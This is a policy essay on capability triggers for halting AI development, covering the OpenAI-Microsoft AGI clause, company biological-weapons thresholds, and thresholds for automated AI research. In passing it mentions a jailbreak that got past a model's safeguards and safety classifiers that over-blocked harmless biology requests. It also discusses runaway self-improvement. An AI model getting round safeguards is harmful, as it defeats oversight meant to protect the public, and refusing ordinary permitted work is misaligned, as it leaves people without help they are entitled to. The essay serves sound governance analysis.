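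Although the threshold was a sum of money, the test concerned earning capacity, which somebody has to forecast, so it was harder to measure than the quantities that arms-control treaties rely on. Microsoft also had a say over the method, so it could delay a declaration it disliked. The threshold was also high. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had written in 2019 that the original cap on profits was "larger than 90% of public companies". When the definition became public, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

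Profit is a poor measure of generality or danger. A narrow product with very high sales could qualify as AGI, while a system that could design a pathogen might earn nothing. The companies had made AGI somewhat easier to verify by measuring profit instead, a trade-off that Finke expects of any such condition.

### What each company wanted

By 2025 the two companies were openly in conflict over the clause. Microsoft had built products such as its Copilot assistants on OpenAI's models. It had access to the technology through 2030, and the only risk to that access was that OpenAI's board might decide the AI could outsmart humans, according to Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*. Microsoft reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare this too early (Fortune, 2025). The contract also reportedly barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI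 until 2030, which made it harder to prepare a replacement for OpenAI's models.

OpenAI had the opposite interest because it was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue and wanted to pay less. In negotiations, it could threaten to declare AGI.

The two chief executives' opinions about AGI matched their companies' interests. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that AGI was within sight. Microsoft's Satya Nadella dismissed such claims as "benchmark hacking" and proposed a different test: whether the world economy grew by 10% a year, roughly three times its usual rate. Both men may have been sincere, but Nadella's standard would have protected Microsoft's rights for a long time, since an AI could outperform most workers years before businesses reorganized around it.

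Microsoft could also block OpenAI's plan to restructure its for-profit arm. It had contributed 85% of the money from OpenAI's investment partners, which gave it an effective veto over major decisions. OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it did not finish the restructuring by the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse*. Microsoft withheld its approval and asked OpenAI to remove the clause. One compromise under discussion would have raised the capability threshold from "AGI" to "artificial superintelligence", which would have postponed any loss to Microsoft.

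### The expert panel

OpenAI and Microsoft announced a settlement on October 28, 2025. OpenAI could restructure, and Microsoft would hold about 27% of the new company. OpenAI would still decide when to declare AGI, but an "independent expert panel" would then have to verify the declaration, according to the joint statement published by Microsoft (2025).

| Microsoft's right | Before verification | After verification |
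|---|---|---|
| License to OpenAI's models and products | Exclusive | Lasts through 2032 and covers post-AGI models, but no longer exclusive |
| Sale of access to OpenAI's models for use in other software | Only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | Exclusivity ends |
| Access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Lasts through 2030 at the latest | Ends |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Continues | Ends |

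Microsoft would therefore have lost much less from a verdict by the panel than from a declaration by OpenAI's board under the 2019 terms. It would have lost the research methods but kept the model weights and the code for running and adjusting the models. As a large shareholder, it would also have recovered part of whatever OpenAI saved on the revenue share.

The companies did not announce who would choose the experts, what evidence they would consider or how long they could take. They also did not describe any way for Microsoft or the panel to begin a review if OpenAI did not declare AGI.

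The settlement also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, which the companies could measure without a declaration. They set these thresholds well above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time.

### How the clause ended

Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that it hadn't changed the world much. The remark was not a formal declaration, and the companies did not treat it as one. On February 27, 2026, as OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement, published by Microsoft, that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged".

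Two months later they dropped the condition. Under the agreement Microsoft (2026) published on April 27, OpenAI will share revenue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement did not mention AGI. Willison reads the phrase about technology progress as the end of the clause, as does Field in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*. Field writes that no panel remains and that OpenAI may never have to announce that it has reached AGI. In July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported a further revision, but the loss of exclusivity it describes was already in the April terms.

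Microsoft and OpenAI said they wanted greater predictability. Fixed dates and a cap make it easier to tell investors what OpenAI will owe, which matters to a company reportedly preparing to go public. Altman had given a more revealing reason in a CNBC interview, according to the Reuters commentary. He considered AGI a "near-term thing", so OpenAI was no longer signing deals that end when it arrives.

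### Whether vagueness killed the clause

Opponents of generality triggers can cite this history as evidence that such triggers don't work. OpenAI and Microsoft could afford good lawyers and had strong reasons to be precise, but they began with a definition nobody could measure, added a profit test, handed the question to experts and finally settled on calendar dates.

The Reuters commentary supports this reading with examples from other industries. Catastrophe bonds pay out to insurers after disasters such as hurricanes. Early versions had opaque terms, and after a hurricane in 2008 a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in court over what the bonds covered. Later bonds have moved toward triggers such as the wind speed at a named location. When one drug company buys another, part of the price may depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain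 date. Both kinds of contract rely on a measurement or decision that an outsider with no stake in the contract makes for other purposes, and nobody makes a comparable one for AGI.

Precise triggers have a drawback in those contracts too. A slow storm can flood a city without reaching the wind speed that triggers a payment. Insurers can accept that gap because they can estimate how much it will cost them and survive the loss. A halt tied to narrow hazards would have the same kind of gap, and the parties might not survive the harm it missed.

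A further problem with blaming vagueness is that OpenAI never declared that it had reached AGI, so nobody tried to apply the definition and failed. Microsoft wanted the clause removed because it stood to lose from it, and Altman avoided similar terms because he expected them to take effect soon. A dangerous-capability trigger with as much money at stake would have come under the same pressure. The episode is better evidence that parties redefine a marker when it becomes expensive than that AGI is a uniquely bad marker, although their turn to a profit-based definition suggests that they found the original wording hard to use.

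The panel took the final decision away from a company that stood to gain from it, and TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* credits it with ending months of uncertainty over who would decide. Both sides accepted the panel within months of a dispute in which OpenAI was rumored to be considering legal action. But they also agreed to terms that let Microsoft keep most of its rights whatever the panel decided, so the dispute may have eased mainly because less depended on the decision.

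The panel provision lasted six months, and the panel never had a declaration to judge. If the provision had survived until the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI could have submitted the model for verification, with about a fifth of its revenue depending on the panel's decision. The experts would have had to interpret the 2018 definition, publicly or privately, and the result would have been the best available evidence on whether a generality trigger can work.

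### From two companies to rival states

The contract differs from a halt in who benefits when the threshold is met. OpenAI knew most about its own models and stood to gain by declaring AGI, so Microsoft feared a false declaration. A state whose developers crossed a treaty's threshold would also know first, but it would lose by admitting it. The October 2025 procedure began only when the developer came forward, and a treaty with the same design would encourage states to stay silent. Inspectors would need the power to open a case themselves.

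They would also need better access than Microsoft had. Its contract gave it the right to OpenAI's technology, yet the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, reportedly complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its obligations. Because OpenAI shared information selectively, Microsoft's teams struggled to understand how OpenAI's models reasoned step by step. Rival governments would start with less access than Microsoft had, and they would have more to hide.

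Courts could enforce the contract, whereas no court can force a major power to stop training a model. This difference mattered less than one might expect, because the companies settled their dispute by negotiation, each using what the other needed as leverage. States also bargain this way, and a government that wanted to weaken a trigger could offer concessions on trade or chip exports, as Microsoft offered its consent to OpenAI's restructuring.

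States might have a stronger reason to keep their agreement. The AGI clause divided money and control between two companies, and declaring AGI would not have made either one safer. Governments that believed a system could kill their citizens would have a shared interest in stopping it, which Microsoft and OpenAI never had. That interest would last only as long as they believed in the danger, and a leading state might come to think it could manage the risk alone.

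The contract was also easier to amend than a treaty with many members would be. OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their terms in private and announced the result in a few bullet points. Amending such a treaty would take longer, which would make it harder for a party to remove a trigger it found inconvenient, but also harder to fix a bad definition. A treaty between only the United States and China would have little of that protection, since two governments could drop a condition almost as easily as the two companies did.

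## Thresholds for help with biological weapons

OpenAI and Microsoft never had to decide whether a particular system was AGI, but since the spring of 2025 developers have repeatedly had to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold for help with biological weapons. Each company sets these thresholds in its safety framework, a policy that names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company must apply once a model has them. The thresholds are the closest existing thing to dangerous-capability triggers, so they offer a direct check on whether people can agree about a named hazard more easily than about general intelligence.

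### The wording and what it obliges

Anthropic's current policy is its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework*, which it revised in April 2025 and in May still called the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The Google DeepMind wording below comes from the September 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework.

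| Threshold | Capability | What the company owes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Keep protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 safeguards |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of novel weapons | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the worst threats |
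| OpenAI, High | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats | Withhold the model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without people | Have sufficient safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | Gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Have a company body approve the case for safety before deployment |

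The main protections under ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) are classifiers, separate models that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also vets users who ask for exemptions, pays outsiders to find ways around the safeguards, and guards the model's weights against theft.

Anthropic and OpenAI each use one threshold for novices and known weapons and another for experts and new weapons, but their terms leave a lot to judgement. Anthropic tries to define its threshold for experts and new weapons, CB-2, in footnotes. They describe a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, a model that could replace specialists who number perhaps in the hundreds, and a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. CB-1, the threshold for novices and known weapons, has no comparable detail, apart from an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background.

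Reaching a biological threshold does not oblige Anthropic or Google DeepMind to stop training. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It now promises delays only in certain scenarios that involve its threshold for automating AI research, and says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company still promises ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do.

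OpenAI's policy comes closest to requiring a halt. Under the April 2025 text, OpenAI must stop developing a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it can also end the halt. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after publicly acknowledging the change.

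### Acting because nobody could rule it out

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had clearly ruled out that earlier models met the threshold, but said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model met it. In a small trial Anthropic ran beforehand, people who planned a mock weapons acquisition with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet.

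OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and completes tasks on its own virtual computer. It treated the system as High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

More than a year later, developers were no more certain. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Claude Mythos 5 passed CB-1, and treated the model as having passed. It classified Claude Opus 5 the same way in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, repeats the sentence from June and explains that the company had treated earlier models "conservatively". OpenAI similarly slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan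 to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

This practice makes agreement much easier. Evaluators who would argue for years over whether a model can significantly help a novice may quickly agree that they cannot rule it out. Companies can accept this lower standard of proof because safeguards cost them far less than stopping would. Once the safeguards are in place, the original question also becomes less urgent, and Anthropic says that it may then go into less detail about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

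The effect of a conditional halt would depend on how much evidence it required. A halt that began whenever a company could not rule out that its model had crossed the threshold would have stopped Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI two months later, but none of these decisions would have triggered a halt that required proof.

### Rewriting the threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has been less willing to treat a model as past CB-2, and it changed the definition shortly before its closest decision. In the February 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, CB-2 covered AI that could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The weapons had to be capable of damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". On May 26 the company replaced "significantly help" with a test of whether the AI could substitute for scarce expertise,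 saying the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026).

The revised threshold requires more help from the model, but the weapon now only has to be comparable to COVID-19 in its consequences.

Mythos 5 came out within weeks. Anthropic decided that it did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The company thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel weapons and materially raise their chances of success, and might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. That sounds a lot like the "significant" help in the February wording, although the old requirement for damage far beyond COVID-19 might still have kept Mythos 5 below the threshold.

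In August Anthropic accepted that its models may give significant uplift to relevant actors without meeting the new definition, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objects that the new wording considers only whether a model can substitute for experts, not other ways it could help. A team that already has an expert, for example, could work much faster with the model.

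Anthropic had little to gain by avoiding the conclusion that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2, because it adopted much of what CB-2 requires anyway. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with new classifiers that block frontier biology research, and gave only vetted users access to Mythos 5's biological abilities. However, its recommendations for the whole industry at CB-2 include security roughly at RAND's SL4, which is meant to resist most operations by the leading state hackers. Anthropic conceded that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. If Anthropic had concluded that the model crossed CB-2, it would have had to admit that it fell short of its own advice, though not that it had broken a binding promise.

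Anthropic made the change openly and gave a reason, and safety policies should improve as people learn more. But a single company could revise the threshold in an ordinary policy update just before testing a model against it. If a halt had depended on CB-2, rival states would have had good reason to ask which version applied.

### How evaluators measure uplift

Evaluators cannot ask people to make a biological weapon with and without AI, so they use safer substitutes, each of which measures only part of what the thresholds describe.

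Automated tests are the cheapest to run. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions that include images, human experts average 22%. Mythos 5 scored 56%, and Anthropic reports 58% for Mythos 5.1 on an updated version. A halt triggered by beating experts at written questions would have begun several models ago. Anthropic plans to drop another automated test, of whether models can get DNA orders past suppliers' screening, because it doubts that high scores show the designs would work.

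Companies also ask specialists to plan a catastrophic scenario with the model and to rate its help. Anthropic's scale runs from 0, for nothing better than a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few people in the world could offer. No expert has yet given any model a 4. Of three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it 0. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves experts meaningful time and fills gaps in neighboring fields.

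These ratings match the wording of the thresholds more closely than a quiz score does. But qualified people using the same model and scale disagreed by three points out of four, so the word "significant" clearly leaves a lot to judgment. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the raters' skill at prompting, since Anthropic finds that getting the best scientific work out of a model takes expertise in both the science and the AI.

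Controlled studies compare groups of people who have different tools or different training.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2024 | 50 biology experts and 50 students | GPT-4 and the internet against the internet alone | Slightly better answers with GPT-4, not statistically significant |
| Anthropic, chemical planning, 2026 | 10 PhD chemists | Seven with Mythos 5, three with only the internet | Moderate uplift; plans plausible on paper but with gaps the model could not close |
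| Anthropic, crop-protection exercise, 2026 | Six PhD biologists, each with an AI expert | Plant-disease specialists against generalists, all with Mythos 5 | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |
| Anthropic, crop-protection exercise, 2026 | Five PhD biologists, each with an AI expert | The same, with Mythos 5.1 | Specialists slightly ahead; graders could not reliably tell the groups apart |

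The crop exercises avoid producing dangerous plans by using a beneficial task, protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. They are relevant to CB-2 because that threshold concerns whether a model can make up for missing specialists. After the first exercise, graders estimated that the teams' 16 hours of work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but no team worked without the model to test this estimate. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with one fewer biologist, the groups' ranking reversed.

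Anthropic weighed this evidence against the model's two main weaknesses, which were poor ideas on open-ended problems and poor strategic judgement. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely proposed anything that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes carried out plans whose flaws it had already identified. Anthropic also could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory.

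MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an independent assessment posted on LessWrong, finds that most of the verdict on Mythos 5.1 depends on exercises of this sort, in which people judged that the model lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice. Outsiders would find these exercises hard to repeat because they require specialists and a version of the model without its usual refusals.

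### Two trials with novices

Two studies from February 2026 tested the claim behind CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold more directly by comparing novices with and without AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial that the research group Active Site ran in a real laboratory. The trial assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either language models or the internet alone. Over several weeks, they worked independently on five tasks that together stood in for a virology workflow. The researchers registered their methods in advance, did not know who was in which group, and had independent judges assess success. At publication, it was the largest public randomized trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology.

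The main result was that AI made no detectable difference. About 5% of the AI group (four people) completed the core of the workflow, compared with about 7% of the internet group (five people). The AI group succeeded somewhat more often on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from moderately less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

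*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers work done on a computer, with very different results. Ten people without a science or technology background answered written questions over two months, and 47 people who had such a background and could program did longer tasks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On three of the four tests with scores from experts, novices with AI beat experts who had used only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all they could from the AI.

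Both results can be right. Written tests don't measure what researchers call tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing and find hard to put into words. Even when a model describes a step correctly, a beginner can perform it badly, fail to notice that anything has gone wrong, or give the model a misleading account of the problem. Errors also add up, so someone with an 80% chance of succeeding at each of ten steps has only an 11% chance of getting through all ten.

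A model's mistakes also do more damage when users cannot spot them. Testers of Mythos 5.1 found that some of the quantities it gave were guesses, and Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

The laboratory trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. Its headline result is less certain than it seems, because so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The trial is also weak evidence about late 2026, because the participants used models several generations older than Mythos 5.1 and people have since had more practice working with AI.

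### What the safeguards did in practice

Deciding that a model might meet a biological threshold changed what the company did, unlike Brockman's announcement about AGI. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the classifiers were stopping too much harmless work, so in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocks by about 85%. The model still refuses dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The boundary is hard to draw because dangerous research can look like ordinary medicine. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from snake venom.

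The safeguards also had a large gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and that staff read the 62 high-risk transcripts the company could not attribute to its own teams or to deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its estimate of the risk that its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

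To its credit, Anthropic published this, but it took eleven months to notice that a safeguard was missing from its own systems. Inspectors who relied on its February report would not have learned of the problem. An agreement that let training continue while safeguards were in place would have to include checks that the safeguards were running.

The US government imposed the most forceful restriction of 2026, outside any company's framework. It placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. The models returned on July 1, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier stops the technique more than 99% of the time. The government acted in response to a failed safeguard, which is easier to demonstrate than a dangerous capability.

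The thresholds also leave a gap between novices and world-leading specialists. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). A trained scientist has more than a basic background, and AI that speeds up their work does not necessarily replace a rare expert. Neither CB-1 nor CB-2 describes that kind of help, although the safeguards Anthropic adopted for CB-1 can still catch it. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) adds that the biological misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its less capable models, not Fable or Mythos. A halt on training stronger systems would have left those models in use.

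### Easier to agree on than AGI, up to a point

Developers defined these thresholds before the models arrived, and people mostly agree on what they are for. Nobody disputes that helping a novice cause a pandemic would be terrible. Rival companies chose similar thresholds and responded in similar ways when their models came close. With AGI, developers did not define thresholds in advance, people did not agree on their purpose, and companies did not converge on thresholds or responses.

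When a threshold names a specific hazard, people can run an experiment that could change their minds about it. Someone who believed in 2025 that chatbots had removed the barrier to laboratory work for novices should be less confident of that after the Active Site trial.

Yet the experiment doesn't establish how much help is too much. A government that wanted to keep training could cite the 5% and 7% completion rates, while one that wanted a halt could cite the upper end of the estimate, 2.6 times, or the fourfold gain on computer-based tasks. Neither could prove the other wrong, because the thresholds rely on terms such as "significant", "meaningful" and "functionally substitute". In this respect they are as open to interpretation as "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The companies have avoided a dispute over the biological thresholds only because they were willing to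 act without knowing whether their models had crossed them.

States could make the threshold less open to interpretation by specifying the experiment in the agreement, including the number of novices, a set of harmless tasks, the tools that the comparison group may use and the difference in success that triggers a halt. No company's threshold is that precise. But the experiment would take time. Participants in the laboratory trial did their work in the summer of 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. A state that waited for such a result would be halting on evidence about an older system, so it would have to either pause training during the trial or accept a rougher test that its rivals could dispute.

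## Thresholds for automating AI research

Unlike the biological thresholds, which concern what outsiders might do with a finished model, research automation happens inside the company that builds the model, often months before a release, and poses a risk even if nobody misuses the model. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* explains why developers still list it beside weapons. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, cites economic models in which AI agents take over AI research and developers then make many years' worth of progress in months. Governments and safety researchers would have only those months to react.

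Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the mechanism as a loop. More capable models do more of the research labor, which adds to the total research effort, although experiments also require chips. That effort then produces more capable models. If each round yields more than the one before, progress keeps speeding up even without new chips. Forecasters call this an intelligence explosion. If a shortage of chips or good ideas weakens any step, AI may speed up progress without causing one.

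Anthropic reasons that automated AI research alone could speed up progress until every other threat on its list, and some not on it, develops very quickly. A halt triggered by research automation would come before those dangers, an advantage that weapons thresholds lack. But it would also have a greater downside. OpenAI argues in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher, so a halt would stop some of the work that might keep later systems under control. Some members of the US Congress still want to ban AI that builds better AI.

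### Three companies and three baselines

| Company and date of text | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress has doubled and AI is plausibly a substantial cause |
| OpenAI, High, April 2025 | AI helps as much as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 |
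| OpenAI, Critical, April 2025 | AI research is fully automated, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI use has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", or AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI at similar cost |

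Karnofsky's sixth tripwire, from 2024, had two parts that recur in these thresholds: replacing researchers and speeding up research. The companies agree on the hazard but measure it against different baselines. Suppose a developer's models improved for a year at twice their earlier pace, mainly because of AI. That developer would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but would be well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires a fivefold speed-up. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether a doubling is "substantial".

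Each company also measures its progress against its own past or a period it chose. A developer that made slow progress in 2024 would double its pace sooner than one that made fast progress, even if both were now progressing at the same rate. States that adopted such a clause would need a common baseline.

### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, but none for AI research. In October 2024, Anthropic changed the replication threshold to a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because it had decided that the ability, at the level first described, did not justify stronger safeguards. It also added a threshold for systems that can significantly advance AI development.

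In March 2025, Anthropic split its new threshold in two. A model would reach the lower one by fully automating entry-level research work, and the upper one by dramatically accelerating "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. The February 2026 rewrite left a single threshold for AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. The current policy has no threshold for entry-level work, although Anthropic concedes that adding earlier and easier-to-measure markers might be sensible.

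Two more revisions followed within five months. On April 2, Anthropic changed how it would judge whether a model had met the threshold, calling the revision mostly a clarification but acknowledging some changes of substance. On July 8, it specified that the threshold would not count as crossed if researchers were running out of good ideas and AI merely kept progress level when it would otherwise have halved. AI would then have doubled progress compared with what would have happened without it, but Anthropic reasons that progress might simply continue at the same rate, whereas it wants to catch the start of runaway improvement.

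That reasoning fits the hazard, since steady progress gives people time to adapt. But it also lets AI do much of a company's research without the company crossing the threshold, as long as overall progress does not speed up and the models cannot replace the whole staff. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### No promise to stop alone

The February 2026 rewrite also removed Anthropic's commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, the part of its policy that most resembled a conditional halt. Anthropic had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

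Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The company still promises to delay in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research-automation threshold.

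- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

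Anthropic added safeguards against biological weapons because it could not rule out that a model was dangerous. For automated AI research, it will delay only if it has strong evidence about its rivals, whose unreleased models it cannot inspect. The promise to delay does not hold if even one competitor is careless.

If Anthropic crosses the threshold outside these situations, it must complete ambitious security projects and keep and analyze central logs of all critical AI development. It must also assess its models' behavior systematically and publish risk reports that an outside expert has reviewed, but none of these obligations requires it to stop training.

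Anthropic's argument is much weaker against a halt that binds every developer at once, because no developer would then gain by continuing. The company writes that its recommendations would work best if third parties governed all relevant frontier developers and countries harmonized their standards.

### Tests that can no longer rule it out

To show that a model is below the threshold, a developer needs a test that any model able to automate research would pass and that its own model fails. Developers are running out of such tests. According to a thread that wunan shared on LessWrong, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, scored near the maximum on all of the company's tests of AI research ability. The thread's writer saw little remaining evidence to rule out an imminent and dramatic acceleration.

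A high score on such a test does not prove that a model can automate research, because real research is longer and messier. But once models reach the maximum score, a stronger model cannot score higher, and the developer loses its best evidence of safety. The problem persisted a year later, when METR's capability update for late 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that these abilities were also getting harder to measure.

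Developers have filled some of the gap by surveying their own staff. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how employees used Claude Opus 4.6 to argue that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) concluded that the evidence did not support this argument, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR also objected that the company had considered only full automation, although research could speed up greatly before then. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of any public report of automated research.

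The next survey was harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that staff felt about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, asked exactly what question staff had been given and how long they had spent answering it. It suggested that Anthropic either state its own view of the speed-up precisely or, if it put little weight on the survey, stop publishing it.

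### Judging Mythos Preview by a slope

With its tests nearly exhausted, Anthropic turned to a capability index, a single score for general ability computed from a model's results on many benchmarks. Anthropic plots each model's score against the date it became available, fits one straight line to the older models and another to the newer ones, and divides the newer slope by the older. A result of 2 means general ability is rising twice as fast as before, which is the speed-up named in the company's threshold.

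The upward trend in capabilities had steepened with Mythos Preview, so whether the model had crossed the threshold depended on the cause. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the advances it could identify and concluded that human researchers had made them without significant help from the weaker AI models available at the time. It therefore judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. It also conceded that this evidence about the cause was the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details were confidential.

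Anthropic also estimated that AI had raised the overall pace of its research by "well short of" a factor of two. This can be consistent with a fourfold gain in productivity, because research needs computing power as well as labor. For example, using numbers from Anthropic's policy, a company might in an ordinary year train with 3 times as much compute and make its algorithms 3 times as efficient, a ninefold gain in all. Doubling the rate of progress would mean making two years' gain, or 81-fold, in one year. If compute still grew only threefold, the algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which normally takes three years.

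Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much labor this takes. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was not involved in its study of Anthropic. She assumes that labor and experimental compute matter about equally in finding better algorithms:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labor × experimental compute)

With compute fixed, tripling the pace requires nine times as much effective labor. This requirement grows with time because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra's rough figure for late 2026 is tenfold. In a July note, METR (2026) had guessed that a 3.5-fold gain in researchers' output would be enough to double the overall pace. If employees were four times as productive with Mythos Preview, Anthropic had reached METR's threshold but was far from Cotra's.

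A general measure had therefore been used in place of a narrow one. An index of many benchmarks shows how quickly models are improving, but not who or what is causing the improvement. Epoch AI, the research group that created the index Anthropic adapted, found that progress on three of its four measures had sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models. Those models produced a one-time jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. A new training method can speed up progress on such an index even if AI did none of the research behind it.

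The substitution still makes sense, because people fear that automated research will make general ability rise too fast. The threshold has named "aggregate capabilities" since at least July 2026. But a main attraction of dangerous-capability triggers was that nobody would have to measure general ability, and a developer has ended up measuring it for one of the most important hazards on the list. Its task is easier than identifying AGI, because the parties would have to agree on a rate of change rather than on how much ability counts as general intelligence.

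### METR inside Anthropic

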